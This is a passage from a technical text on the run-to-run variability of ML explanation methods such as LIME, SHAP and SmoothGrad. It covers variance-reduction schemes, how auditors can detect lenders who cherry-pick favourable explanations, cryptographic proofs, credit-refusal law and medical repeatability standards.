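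A fixed number of samples wastes time on easy cases and is too small for hard ones. A stopping rule instead keeps sampling until the result is precise enough. S-LIME, by Zhengze Zhou, Giles Hooker and Fei Wang, uses such a rule when choosing LIME's features. It adds features to the linear model one at a time, and before each addition it tests whether the best candidate is clearly better than the second best. If not, it estimates how many more copies of the input are needed to decide, draws them and tests again.

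The number of copies needed can vary widely. Suppose two superpixels have coefficients of 0.10 and 0.08, with 50 superpixels in total and τ = 0.2, as in the earlier calculation for LIME. With 1,000 copies, the standard error of the difference is 0.018, almost as large as the difference of 0.02. It takes about 3,100 copies for the difference to reach 1.96 standard errors. If the coefficients were 0.100 and 0.098, it would take about 307,000, and if they were equal, no number would be enough. Any such rule therefore needs an upper limit on copies and should report a tie when it reaches that limit.

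Ian Covert and Su-In Lee proposed a stopping rule for Kernel SHAP based on the SHAP values instead of their ranking. Sampling stops when the largest standard error falls below a chosen share of the range between the highest and lowest values. If the highest value is 0.20, the lowest is 0.03, and the share is 1%, sampling stops once every standard error is below 0.0017. This is precise enough to clearly order features with values of 0.06 and 0.05, but not features with values of 0.051 and 0.050.

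This rule covers only the error from sampling coalitions. On Give Me Some Credit, Kernel SHAP evaluated every coalition, so the rule would have measured no error, even though runs with different background rows often disagreed on the leading feature. Testing repeatedly also gives the rule more chances to stop because of a lucky batch, so its real error rate is higher than that of a single test.

### Getting more from each sample

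Some sampling schemes give a smaller error from the same number of model runs. The simplest is to draw in opposite pairs. In the lending example with row A, ten random orders could give the loan 28 points and savings 12, instead of 20 each. If the program draws five random orders and uses each one forwards and backwards, each of the two features joins later exactly half the time, so both get 20 points in every run. If three features must be present together, pairing halves the variance of the error but does not remove it. For Kernel SHAP, Covert and Lee similarly pair each coalition with the coalition of all the features it left out.

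SmoothGrad can use each noise pattern twice, once with its signs reversed. For the single ReLU at x = 0, one gradient in each pair is 0 and the other is 1, so every run gives exactly 0.5. At x = σ, the variance falls by only about a fifth. Pairing can also double the variance compared with ordinary sampling. This happens when a gradient changes by the same amount whichever way the noise points, because the second half of each pair then adds no information.

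Low-discrepancy sequences extend the idea by spreading all the samples evenly. For a single ReLU with one noise value, 50 evenly spread samples give an estimate within 0.01 of the target, whereas 50 random samples give a standard error of up to 0.071. This advantage shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions grows, and SmoothGrad's noise for a colour photo has 150,528 dimensions.

The Sobol attribution method, by Thomas Fel and colleagues, keeps the number of dimensions manageable by masking the cells of a coarse grid. It measures how much of the variation in the class score each cell accounts for, alone or together with others. This quantity differs from the one RISE estimates and has no sign, so a region that lowers the score can look as important as one that raises it. If the program always uses the same sequence, reruns agree, but some error remains, as it does with a fixed seed.

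Control variates correct an estimate using a quantity whose true average is already known. In RISE, that quantity is each cell's visibility, which should average one half. Subtracting the average class score from every score before weighting the masks removes most of the error from uneven visibility without changing the order of the target values. The broken classifier would then get a flat map, and most of the sevenfold disadvantage against LIME estimated earlier would disappear.

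A similar trick works for SHAP if a simple model with known Shapley values behaves much like the complicated one. The program then estimates only the difference between the two models' Shapley values. If the sampling errors for the two models correlate at 0.9, the variance falls to 19% of what it was. If the simple model is a poor match, the variance falls very little.

Leverage-score sampling, which Hwang and colleagues credit to Musco and Witter, changes how often Kernel SHAP draws each coalition. A coalition's leverage measures how strongly its output can influence the regression. For Shapley values, sampling by leverage makes all coalition sizes equally likely. Ordinary Kernel SHAP, as Captum describes it, draws coalitions of k out of M features with probability proportional to 1/(k(M − k)). With ten features, 20% of its draws are coalitions of one feature and only 7% are coalitions of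 five, while leverage sampling draws each size 11% of the time. The regression corrects for these frequencies, so the Shapley values being estimated stay the same.

These schemes differ in how they draw noise, masks or coalitions, but SHAP's background rows are a separate source of error. Hwang and colleagues tested two alternatives to choosing these rows at random. One was Compress Then Explain, and the other sorted the training data by the model's prediction and took 20 rows from each fifth. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the feature that ranked first overall also ranked first in 70.2% of runs with random rows and 80.3% with Compress Then Explain. This gain is worthwhile, but a different feature still ranked first in about one run in five.

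### Stable explanations that miss the target

Hwang and colleagues also tested K-Means, which summarises the training data as 100 artificial rows. It groups similar rows into clusters, averages each cluster, and rounds each value in the average to the nearest one in the data. The resulting row may not match any real person. K-Means starts from a random point, but reruns of SHAP with these summaries hardly differed.

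This can go wrong when, as in the lending example, the training data is split evenly between rows A and B. After rounding, a single-row summary is either A or B, so the large loan gets either 20 or 40 points in every run instead of 30.

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues compared the K-Means explanations with a reference that used all 36,000 training rows and every coalition. At least one of the top three features was different in 78 to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. The K-Means scores were also further from the reference than scores from random rows, with an average distance of 0.026 to 0.051 compared with 0.006 to 0.010.

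The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison:

| Choice of 100 background rows | Explanations whose top three differ from the full-data reference |
|---|---|
| K-Means | 89% |
| Compress Then Explain | 16% |
| Random | 6% |

The method whose results changed least between reruns was by far the furthest from the full-data explanation. The figures for neural networks are less certain, because the model outputs implied by the sampled and reference explanations did not always match. For FT-Transformer, they differed by up to 0.22. The tree models did not have this problem.

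Hwang and colleagues say that K-Means estimates a different target and is not simply wrong. An analyst who wants to compare a borrower with 100 typical profiles could defend using it. Most SHAP users probably choose the K-Means summary for speed and assume it represents the full data, so for them the agreement between reruns is misleading.

### Methods without random draws

DLIME, a deterministic version of LIME by Muhammad Rehman Zafar and Naimul Khan, replaces the random samples with real data. It clusters the training rows, finds the cluster closest to the case being explained and fits the linear model to the rows in that cluster. This avoids improbable combinations of features, but it requires access to the training data, and the number of rows is fixed. In a dataset like Diabetes, with 313 training rows, a cluster may be small or contain patients who are not very similar. Correlated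 features also stay correlated within the cluster, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. Adding one more patient to the training data could change the clusters and therefore the explanation.

SHAP has an exact algorithm for decision trees and models built from them, such as random forests, but it doesn't work for neural networks. The algorithm goes through each tree once while keeping track of all coalitions, so it doesn't have to run the model separately for each. One version fills in absent features using the number of training examples that went down each branch. Another uses background rows, and its results still vary between runs if each run draws new rows. The two versions can give different values for the same prediction.

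Integrated Gradients has no random step if the baseline is fixed, but someone has to choose the baseline. *Captum*, the paper that introduced the Captum library, says that this choice affects the quality of the attributions and needs care, and lists black images, white images and their average as common options. Black pixels score zero with a black baseline but can score high with a white one. The version in Captum's *Neuron Attribution* documentation uses zeros if the user sets no baseline. Zero is black for a model that takes values from 0 to 1, but an average colour for a model whose inputs have had the mean subtracted.

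The method also approximates a continuous path with a limited number of steps, which causes the same numerical error in every run. Users can check this error because the scores should add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for the baseline, and Captum can report how far off the sum is. Plain SmoothGrad maps can't be checked this way because their scores have no known total.

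### Reporting several runs

An analyst can report the variation between runs instead of hiding it. Averaging several runs also improves the estimate. Averaging four SmoothGrad runs with 50 samples each is equivalent to one run with 200. Similarly, when SHAP evaluates all coalitions, averaging five runs with 100 background rows each gives the exact explanation for the combined 500 rows, counting repeated rows each time they appear. Averaging would not help with K-Means, because all the runs share the same distortion.

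A confidence interval shows how precise the average is. In the German Credit refusal, the score for credit amount had a median of 0.042 and a standard deviation of about 0.03 between runs. The 95% interval for an average of five runs is about ±0.037, so an interval centered on 0.042 barely excludes zero. Narrowing it to ±0.01 would take about 35 runs.

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, by Dylan Slack and colleagues, produce intervals from a single run. They replace the usual regression with a Bayesian one, which gives each coefficient a range of plausible values, and they can estimate how many more samples are needed to reach a chosen interval width. The intervals describe uncertainty about the linear model's coefficients, so with enough samples they become very narrow even if a linear model describes the classifier badly. Hwang and colleagues also note that the evaluation of these methods did not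 cover disagreement about rankings. Overlapping intervals don't show how often two features will swap ranks, because that also depends on whether their errors rise and fall together.

When readers see only a short list of features, the share of runs in which a feature makes the list is a more direct measure. Zhang, Song and colleagues reported LIME's choices this way, and they mention that Lee and colleagues had earlier combined the superpixel colours from several runs into one picture. These shares are estimates. A feature that makes the top three in four of five runs could have a long-run share anywhere from 28 to 99%, so the four-out-of-five rule that Hwang and colleagues use for illustration cannot separate reliable features from doubtful ones very well. With 100 runs, a share of 80% is accurate to about 8 percentage points.

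Hwang and colleagues also measure the stability of a person's ranking with a single number. They generate many sets of five rankings by randomly disturbing a common order, then calculate the share of sets that disagree at least as much as the five real runs. This share was 68% for the median German Credit applicant but only 0.2% for the applicant in the refusal example, whose real rankings disagreed more than almost all the simulated sets. The share depends on how strongly the simulation disturbs the order, and they stress that it is not the probability that the explanation is correct.

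Heatmaps are harder to test because they have so many pixels. A program can compute each pixel's standard error from the VarGrad map and show only pixels whose average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But if none of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image mattered, about 2,500 would still pass this test by chance. A stricter cutoff removes most of these, but also some faint pixels that do matter.

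### Certificates against changes to the input

A saliency map can be identical on every rerun and still change when the image changes slightly, as the plain gradient does. Certified robustness addresses this problem. A certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee with a small chance of error, that a result stays the same for every input change up to a certain size.

In 2025, Alaa Anani and colleagues proposed certificates for individual pixels of a saliency map. Their method makes many noisy copies of the image, computes a map for each, and labels the highest-scoring pixels in each map as important and the rest as unimportant. A pixel gets a final label if a test shows that at least a share q of all possible noisy copies would give it that label, with q above one half. Otherwise, the method leaves the pixel unlabeled.

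The guarantee follows from the shape of the normal distribution. With noise of standard deviation σ, the majority vote cannot change as long as the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images is below σ·Φ⁻¹(q), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and q = 0.75, this limit is 0.17. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour photo, alters each value by about a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. The guarantee would cover larger changes per pixel if they were confined to a few pixels, but saving the photo again as a JPEG could easily exceed the limit.

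The certificates also vary between reruns because they come from random samples. A pixel whose true share of votes is close to q may get a label in one run and none in the next. Two runs should very rarely give the same pixel opposite labels, because at least one of them would have to make an error that the test keeps unlikely. The drawback is that the certified map is coarser than an ordinary one, with only three values (important, unimportant and undecided). It also shows the result of a majority vote over noisy copies of the photo, which may differ from the map of the original.

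## Auditing explanations that change between runs

An auditor of a decision system may be a regulator, a consultant hired by a lender, or a researcher who collects decisions from many applicants. Auditors can use explanations to check whether the reasons a lender gave are true, to see whether a model relies on a forbidden feature such as sex or race, or to compare how a model treated two people. All three tasks are harder when explanations change between runs. A provider who controls the software can also rerun the explanation method and pick a favourable result without falsifying anything.

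### How rerun variation disturbs an audit

Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that savings, checking account and credit history counted most against her. An auditor then runs SHAP on the same model and application and gets a different top three. The lender may have given false reasons, or both may have used SHAP correctly with different random draws. On the German Credit data, 28% of pairs of runs disagreed on the top three, so an auditor who treated every mismatch as a false statement would wrongly accuse an honest lender that often. The auditor would learn more by running SHAP 50 times and counting how often each stated reason makes the top three. If a reason never does, its long-run rate is probably below 6%, and random sampling is unlikely to explain why the lender listed it.

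An auditor looking for a forbidden feature may miss it if she runs the explanation only once. If a model uses the applicant's sex, but sex drops out of the top three features in 20% of runs, three independent runs will all miss it only 0.8% of the time. A small score for sex doesn't prove that the model uses it, because LIME, and Kernel SHAP when it samples coalitions, can give a non-zero score to a feature that the model ignores. The auditor can test this more simply by changing only the entry for sex and running the model again. If the output changes, the model uses sex, but if it doesn't, the model may still use sex for other applicants or rely on another feature that stands in for it, such as occupation.

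A feature's absence from an explanation matters because people find it reassuring. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) describes an experiment in which the researchers built a bail classifier that used race and gender, and an explanation of it that left out both and mentioned features such as earlier jail terms instead. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation as when they saw the classifier's actual rules. The researchers designed the explanation to mislead, so the figure doesn't apply to features that random sampling happens to drop. The result does suggest that a provider could gain trust by showing an explanation that leaves out sensitive features.

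A comparison between two applicants includes the sampling error from both of their scores. In the German Credit refusal, the score for credit amount had a standard deviation of about 0.03 between runs. If two applicants with identical data each get a separate run, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.042, which can look like unequal treatment. The auditor can reduce this error by using the same random draws for both applicants. If the errors then correlate at 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.013. Across many cases, however, shared draws can create a false pattern, as a fixed seed does with RISE.

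### Choosing among runs

A provider who dislikes an explanation can run the method again. If sex is among the top three features in 80% of runs, ten independent runs have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one top-three list without it. In general, if a share p of runs omits the feature, the chance of at least one such list in m independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^m.

| Share of runs that omit the feature | Chance with 1 run | With 10 runs | With 50 runs |
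|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

The list the provider publishes is a genuine output of the method, and anyone who reruns the software with the same seed will get the same list. Selection can also happen without bad intent. A developer who finds a heatmap implausible, assumes something went wrong and keeps the next one has selected among runs, though she may not think of it that way.

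### Telling selection from chance

A single list that omits sex is weak evidence that the provider selected it from several runs. A provider who looks for such a list among ten runs publishes one in 89% of cases, and a provider who runs the method once does so in 20%, so selection makes such a list only about 4.5 times as likely. If one provider in 20 selects, one such list raises the probability that its provider does so from 5% to 19%. Three in a row from the same provider raise it to 82%.

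The difference becomes obvious with more cases. Among 20 refusals, the auditor should expect about four lists that omit sex if the provider is honest, and about 18 if the provider selects which run to report. She needs access to the model for this test, because she has to rerun the method herself to learn that an honest provider's lists would omit sex 20% of the time.

The auditor can also use the scores to detect selection. If the provider runs each case ten times and always publishes the run with the lowest score for sex, the published score will be about 1.54 standard deviations below the average on typical assumptions. The auditor can rerun each of the 20 cases once and subtract her score from the published one. Without selection, these differences should average zero, with a standard error of about 0.32 standard deviations, so a gap of 1.54 would be hard to explain by chance.

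Both tests assume that every applicant gets separate random draws. An honest lender who uses one seed for all applicants may also use the same background rows for them, and an unlucky set of rows could then remove sex from most of the lists. The auditor would have to rerun the whole batch with other seeds to see how often this happens.

Random sampling alone also changes the lists in both directions. It sometimes removes sex from the top three and, where sex usually ranks fourth, sometimes adds it. Lists that differ from the auditor's reruns only in ways that favour the provider are therefore suspicious. The auditor can settle the matter more directly with logs that show how many times the provider ran the method for each case and that the provider cannot edit afterwards.

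### When provider and recipient have opposed interests

Selection among runs is a small part of a broader problem. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants an informative explanation, from adversarial ones, in which the provider and the recipient have opposed interests. A developer debugging her own model is in a cooperative setting. A bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may contest it is in an adversarial one, and has a reason to prefer an explanation that the applicant can't use against it.

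Their argument concerns post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model has made its decision. Such an explanation can justify trust or support a complaint only if it is correct. But they argue that for a complicated model, there is no uniquely correct account of how much each feature contributed, because every method makes its own assumptions about what to measure. The provider can choose the method, its settings, the reference data (SHAP's background data) and even the model, since many models may be about equally accurate. An outsider can reject absurd choices, but has no objective ground for rejecting a plausible one that suits the provider.

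Bordt and colleagues illustrate this with standard datasets. Four explanation methods gave markedly different scores for the same person and income model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations differed for a patient for whom they made the same prediction. In a breast-cancer example, SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. These examples show that the provider can choose among explanations, but they don't measure how often the choice would change what an applicant is told.

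An auditor who can query the model should therefore ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing approval rates on data she has chosen. Without access to the model, she can't check whether the explanations are related to its decisions at all.

This argument is convincing when the question is whether a model discriminates across many applicants. It is less convincing for a single refusal, because the applicant still needs a reason, and testing her application alone, for example by raising her savings to see whether the decision changes, is itself a kind of explanation. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that direct tests may resemble explanation methods, but say the important point is that the examiner designs and runs them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who controls the method. Choosing the random seed is one of the weaker forms of control,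 because taking more samples reduces the seed's influence but not that of the method or the reference data.

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that, for privacy reasons, gives an auditor only a sample of its data. The auditor uses SHAP to measure how much a sensitive feature contributes to a difference in outcomes between two groups. By choosing a biased background sample, the company could cut that feature's score by up to 90% without changing the model. The auditor's statistical tests of the sample did not detect the bias. In one example with census income data, gender went from the most negative score to sixth place.

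Reproducing the company's figures wouldn't reveal the bias, because an auditor who runs the standard SHAP software on the same biased sample gets the same scores. Laberge and colleagues also consider a company that repeatedly draws fair samples and keeps the most favourable one. They dismiss this as impractical because an average over many people varies so little that the company would need an enormous number of draws. Choosing among fair runs therefore mainly threatens explanations of single decisions, whereas a biased sample can also distort an audit of the whole model.

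### Taking the choice away from the provider

Before any applications arrive, a lender can publish a rule for setting seeds, such as computing each seed from the application number. The auditor can then recompute any explanation to check that the lender followed the rule. The lender could still test several rules on old applications and publish the most favourable, but if each applicant gets a separate draw, little of that advantage would carry over to new applications. More of it could carry over if the rule gave every applicant the same seed, and so the same background rows. The lender must also be unable to choose the application numbers, since it could use them to choose the seeds.

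The auditor can choose the seed after the lender has fixed the model, settings and background data. This prevents the lender from picking a seed that gives the explanation it wants, but an auditor with an interest in the result could still pick one. If the seed is computed from two numbers, one from each side, and each side fixes its number without knowing the other's, neither controls the seed.

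Requiring an average of several runs makes choosing a particular seed less useful, no matter who chooses it. For the example, the table shows how often a list based on the average scores would omit sex if one other feature competes with it for third place and the errors are normally distributed.

| Runs in each average | Lists that omit sex | Chance of at least one such list in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
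| 1 | 20% | 89% |
| 4 | 5% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 20 | below 0.01% | 0.1% |

If each average uses ten runs, the provider would have to run the method 100 times for a 4% chance of success. Averaging can't separate exactly tied features. It also can't correct a biased background, so the auditor should draw the background rows herself or check how the provider drew them.

### Proving how an explanation was computed

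All these rules are easy to check if the auditor can rerun the model, but companies often keep their models secret. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use cryptography to let an applicant check that a lender computed a LIME explanation as declared, without seeing the model's weights. A commitment binds the lender to particular weights without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof then convinces the applicant that the lender did the calculation correctly with those weights, again without revealing them. The system works as follows:

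1. The lender commits to the model's weights and to a secret random number. It also commits to LIME's settings or makes them public.
2. The applicant submits her data with a random number of her own.
3. The lender adds the two numbers to get a key, which determines LIME's random samples.
4. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and the proof, and the applicant's software checks the proof.

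The lender can't adjust its number after seeing the applicant's, so it can't search for a favourable seed. It might get around this by claiming a technical failure and asking for a new number whenever the explanation is unwelcome. Auditors would therefore need a record of abandoned attempts as well as completed ones.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets with 14 to 23 features, including German Credit. With 300 samples per explanation, creating a proof for a neural network took up to about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Checking it took at most about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most about 13 kilobytes. At 1.5 minutes per proof, a lender with 1,000 refusals a day would need about 25 hours to create each day's proofs, though the researchers did not explicitly split the work among processors. The networks were tiny, with 16 units per hidden layer, so these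 times are a poor guide to image classifiers.

The proof doesn't reduce sampling error, so a new pair of random numbers could still put different features on the list. Yadav and colleagues note that the proof also can't stop a lender from training a model to produce harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions. They see verification as one of several requirements for a trustworthy explanation, along with faithfulness, stability and resistance to manipulation.

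### What an audit record must hold

An auditor may want to recompute an explanation years after the decision, when the lender has replaced both the model and the software. The seed alone is then of little use. She needs the following:

| Item to keep | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights and the code that prepares its inputs | Retraining or a different way of scaling the inputs can change the explanation |
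| The input exactly as the model received it | Even resaving a photo can change a gradient map |
| The output that the method explained | Scores for a probability differ from scores for the model's raw output |
| The method, the library version and every setting, including defaults | Default values differ between libraries and can change with an update |
| The background rows themselves | A description such as "100 random rows" does not identify them |
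| The random draws, or all seeds with the generators and the order of use | One seed may not control every draw |
| The hardware, batch size and versions of supporting software | They can affect rounding and sometimes the random numbers |
| The number of runs, all their results and the rule for combining them | Without these, she can't rule out selection |
| The full scores, and the list or heatmap that the recipient saw | She has to compare the recomputed explanation with something |

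The explanation itself belongs in the record even if the lender could recompute it. A recomputed list shows what the software produces now, but a dispute may depend on what the applicant was told and acted on. Recomputing can also fail, for instance if a graphics processor is no longer available. Storage space is rarely an obstacle, since the scores for 16 features need almost none and a 224 by 224 heatmap with four bytes per pixel needs about 200 kilobytes. If the lender deposits a digital fingerprint of the file with a third party on the day of the decision, it can't later substitute a better explanation without detection. A stored explanation only proves what the lender said, so checking whether it was right still requires the other items in the record.

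### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that a lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

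The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

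The commentary allows various ways of selecting the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Another is to compare her with all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons. Suppose she gets 20 points for savings and 10 for time at her address. If people at or just above the pass mark average 35 for savings and 30 for time at their address, her largest shortfall is 20 points, for time at her address. If all applicants average 50 and 35, her largest shortfall is 30 points, for savings.

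For a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, these shortfalls are exact SHAP values with the signs reversed, with the comparison group as the background data. The commentary therefore accepts two targets that can rank the reasons differently. Neither calculation has a random step if the lender uses the whole comparison group. A model in which factors interact has no separate score for each factor, so a lender would need another method, such as SHAP. The commentary allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two examples, but it is unclear how this test applies to a model without factor scores.

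These provisions do not require a method to give identical reasons each time a lender runs it, but variation between runs may still be a legal problem because the reasons must be accurate. If sampling error drops a principal reason, the notice is incomplete, even if the lender ran the method only once and in good faith. The risk is greater because a lender may refuse credit first and give the reasons only if the applicant asks. If it computes the reasons once for the applicant and again for a later audit, the two lists may differ.

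Lenders must also keep records, generally for 25 months after notifying the applicant, or 12 months for business credit. The CFPB rule covers information used to evaluate the application and a copy of any written statement of reasons, which preserves the list that the applicant received. The rule probably does not cover seeds and background rows, because the lender used them to explain the decision rather than to make it.

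The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew two circulars on refusal notices in May 2025, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains in the commentary. One circular dealt with decisions based on complex algorithms. The other, which the CFPB (2023) had issued to address AI and complex credit models, dealt with whether lenders could rely on a checklist of sample reasons that did not accurately describe the real ones.

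In April 2026, the agency also finalised amendments to Regulation B, effective July 21. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three main changes, which concern disparate impact (rules that disadvantage a group without mentioning it), discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes. None of them concerns the reasons lenders give for refusing credit. But with the disparate-impact provisions gone, cases may depend more on whether a model used a protected characteristic directly, which a selected or manipulated feature list could obscure.

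### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Bordt and colleagues read a draft of the EU AI Act as containing no general duty to explain decisions. Article 86 of the final Act gives a person a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The systems covered include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

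Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, in force since July 27, had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is less clear whether the delay also affects Article 86. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on which systems count as high-risk, and the rules for deciding that are in the same chapter as those duties.

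Article 86 doesn't require a particular explanation method, numerical scores or a ranked list of features, and it doesn't require repeated explanations to match. An organisation could describe the system's role accurately without using SHAP or LIME. If it uses a list from one of these methods to describe the main elements of a decision, and a rerun returns different features, the applicant would have grounds to question whether the explanation was meaningful.

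## What medicine expects of a repeated measurement

Credit law requires a lender's reasons to be accurate, but it doesn't specify how closely two runs must agree. Medicine has dealt with that question for decades, because few clinical measurements give exactly the same number twice. Doctors accept this variation if they know how large it is and it is small compared with the change they are looking for.

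### How doctors tell change from noise

A PET scan can show how much radioactive sugar a tumour takes up. Doctors often use SUVmax, the highest uptake at any point in the tumour, adjusted for the injected dose and the patient's weight. A fall during chemotherapy may mean that the drug is working, but a second scan would give a slightly different value even if the tumour had not changed. The Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance, which the Radiological Society of North America set up to standardise such measurements, estimates the standard deviation between repeat scans at 10 to 12% of the value. It counts a rise of at least 39% or a fall of at least 28% as a real change, with 95% confidence.

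These limits come from the repeatability coefficient, applied to ratios instead of differences. With a spread of 12%, the natural logarithms of two repeat values differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × 0.12 = 0.333 in 95% of pairs. Since e^0.333 is 1.39 and e^−0.333 is 0.72, the limits are +39% and −28%.

Suppose a tumour has an SUVmax of 8.0 before treatment and 6.4 at the next scan. An unchanged tumour could produce this 20% fall, so the doctor can't conclude that the drug is working. She can't conclude that it isn't working either, because the fall could also be real. A fall of 35%, to 5.2, would be outside the range expected of an unchanged tumour. These limits apply only if both scans follow the same protocol, including the waiting time after the injection.

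SmoothGrad's random variation is not obviously too large by this standard. In the single-ReLU example with 50 samples, the repeatability coefficient was 0.20 for a true value of 0.50, or 40%, which is close to the PET limits. But the PET figure comes from repeat scans of patients, and doctors have criteria for how large a fall counts as a response to treatment. A hospital that receives a heatmap usually has no measurement of how much it varies between runs and no agreed threshold for a meaningful change.

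Repeated software analyses of a stored image should also vary less than repeated scans, because the patient and the scanner stay the same. *The development of “automated visual evaluation” for cervical cancer screening*, an article on software that looks for precancer in photos of the cervix, compares such an algorithm to a thermometer. It describes reproducibility as the essential first test: the algorithm should give virtually identical outputs when it processes the same image repeatedly. It separately discusses near-duplicates, which are photos taken one after another. A small movement of the woman or the camera between these photos changes the pixel values and can change the prediction. The article recommends that developers measure and report this variation before anyone uses the software for clinical decisions.

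Clinical laboratories often aim to keep a test's own standard deviation below half of the natural variation within a person, a rule of thumb that helps to decide how much random variation a method may add. Independent variances add, so the total spread is then at most √(1 + 0.5²) = 1.12 times the natural spread, an increase of 12%. For a heatmap, the variation between near-duplicate images could take the place of the natural variation. Sampling error below half of that would add little to the total, so reducing it further would bring little benefit.

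### Locked algorithms and unseeded heatmaps

In April 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on AI software that changes after it reaches the market. The paper describes a locked algorithm as one that returns the same result each time it gets the same input and does not change with use.

Suppose a device gives an X-ray an 82% probability of pneumonia and draws a SmoothGrad heatmap beside it, using fresh noise on each run. Read literally, the FDA discussion paper's description of a locked algorithm fits the prediction but not the heatmap, because the same X-ray produces a different map every time. However, the FDA wanted to distinguish locked algorithms from those that keep learning from new data, and it probably did not have random sampling in mind. A fixed seed would make the heatmap fit the description without making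 it more accurate. The discussion paper also has no legal force.

In its 2022 guidance on quantitative imaging, the FDA takes an approach closer to how doctors treat a PET value. For devices that derive numerical values from medical images, it asks manufacturers to assess the uncertainty of those values and give users the information they need to interpret them. The guidance clearly covers software that reports a tumour's volume. It probably doesn't cover a colour overlay without stated values, but it might cover a device that reports what percentage of the total attribution lies in the left lung.

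A heatmap can also affect which US rules a product must meet. The regulation for triage software, which moves urgent scans up a radiologist's reading list, excludes devices that highlight a location in the original image. Software that directs a doctor's attention to possibly abnormal parts of an image belongs to another category, and its maker must show that it improves readers' performance. A study of that improvement could easily miss differences between runs because, like a benchmark score, it averages over many cases.

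More recent FDA documents on AI devices include a January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled software and a guidance on getting planned updates authorised in advance. None of them appears to limit how much a heatmap may vary between runs. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, notes that regulators emphasise transparency in defined circumstances but do not necessarily require a specific explanation method.

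### Whether a heatmap is a measurement

A heatmap is arguably a measurement, because the method gives every pixel a number and the colours show which numbers are larger. SmoothGrad also has an exactly defined target map. That map is a property of the model and the image, not of the patient, but doctors may still use it to draw conclusions about patients. For example, a doctor who chooses a biopsy site based on the brightest spot is using the network as a measuring instrument.

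The opposing view is that a heatmap only helps a radiologist read the image. She examines the X-ray herself and uses the map to decide where to look again. The map's colours have no unit, and no one compares them with a normal range. On this view, the map should be judged by whether she reads more accurately with it, and a difference between runs matters only if it changes her reading.

Evidence on accuracy supports the more modest role for saliency maps. In *Solving the 'black box'*, Ridley describes a study led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School that compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten conditions on chest X-rays. All seven did worse than the radiologists, and the researchers concluded that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* likewise calls explanations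 a tool for oversight, not proof that a prediction is correct.

But oversight also needs some repeatability. The same review describes pneumothorax models that rely on chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition, instead of signs of the condition itself. A radiologist can notice this if the heatmap highlights the drain. If it does so in only half of the runs, she has an even chance of missing the problem on a single run. The review compares explanations to cockpit instruments, whose limits pilots need to know and keep in mind. A heatmap that helps radiologists read images may not need a precise value for every pixel, but it should highlight the same regions from run to run.

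### Eight saliency methods on chest X-rays

The best-known test of saliency maps in radiology uses "repeatability" in a different sense. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two public sets of chest X-rays. One set has 10,675 images, with outlines of any pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), and the other has 14,863, with boxes around areas of pneumonia.

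The eight methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. XRAI divides the image into regions and ranks them using Integrated Gradients. Arun and colleagues applied four criteria:

1. **Utility:** whether the map highlights the marked disease. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high if the brightest pixels cover the marked area and little else.
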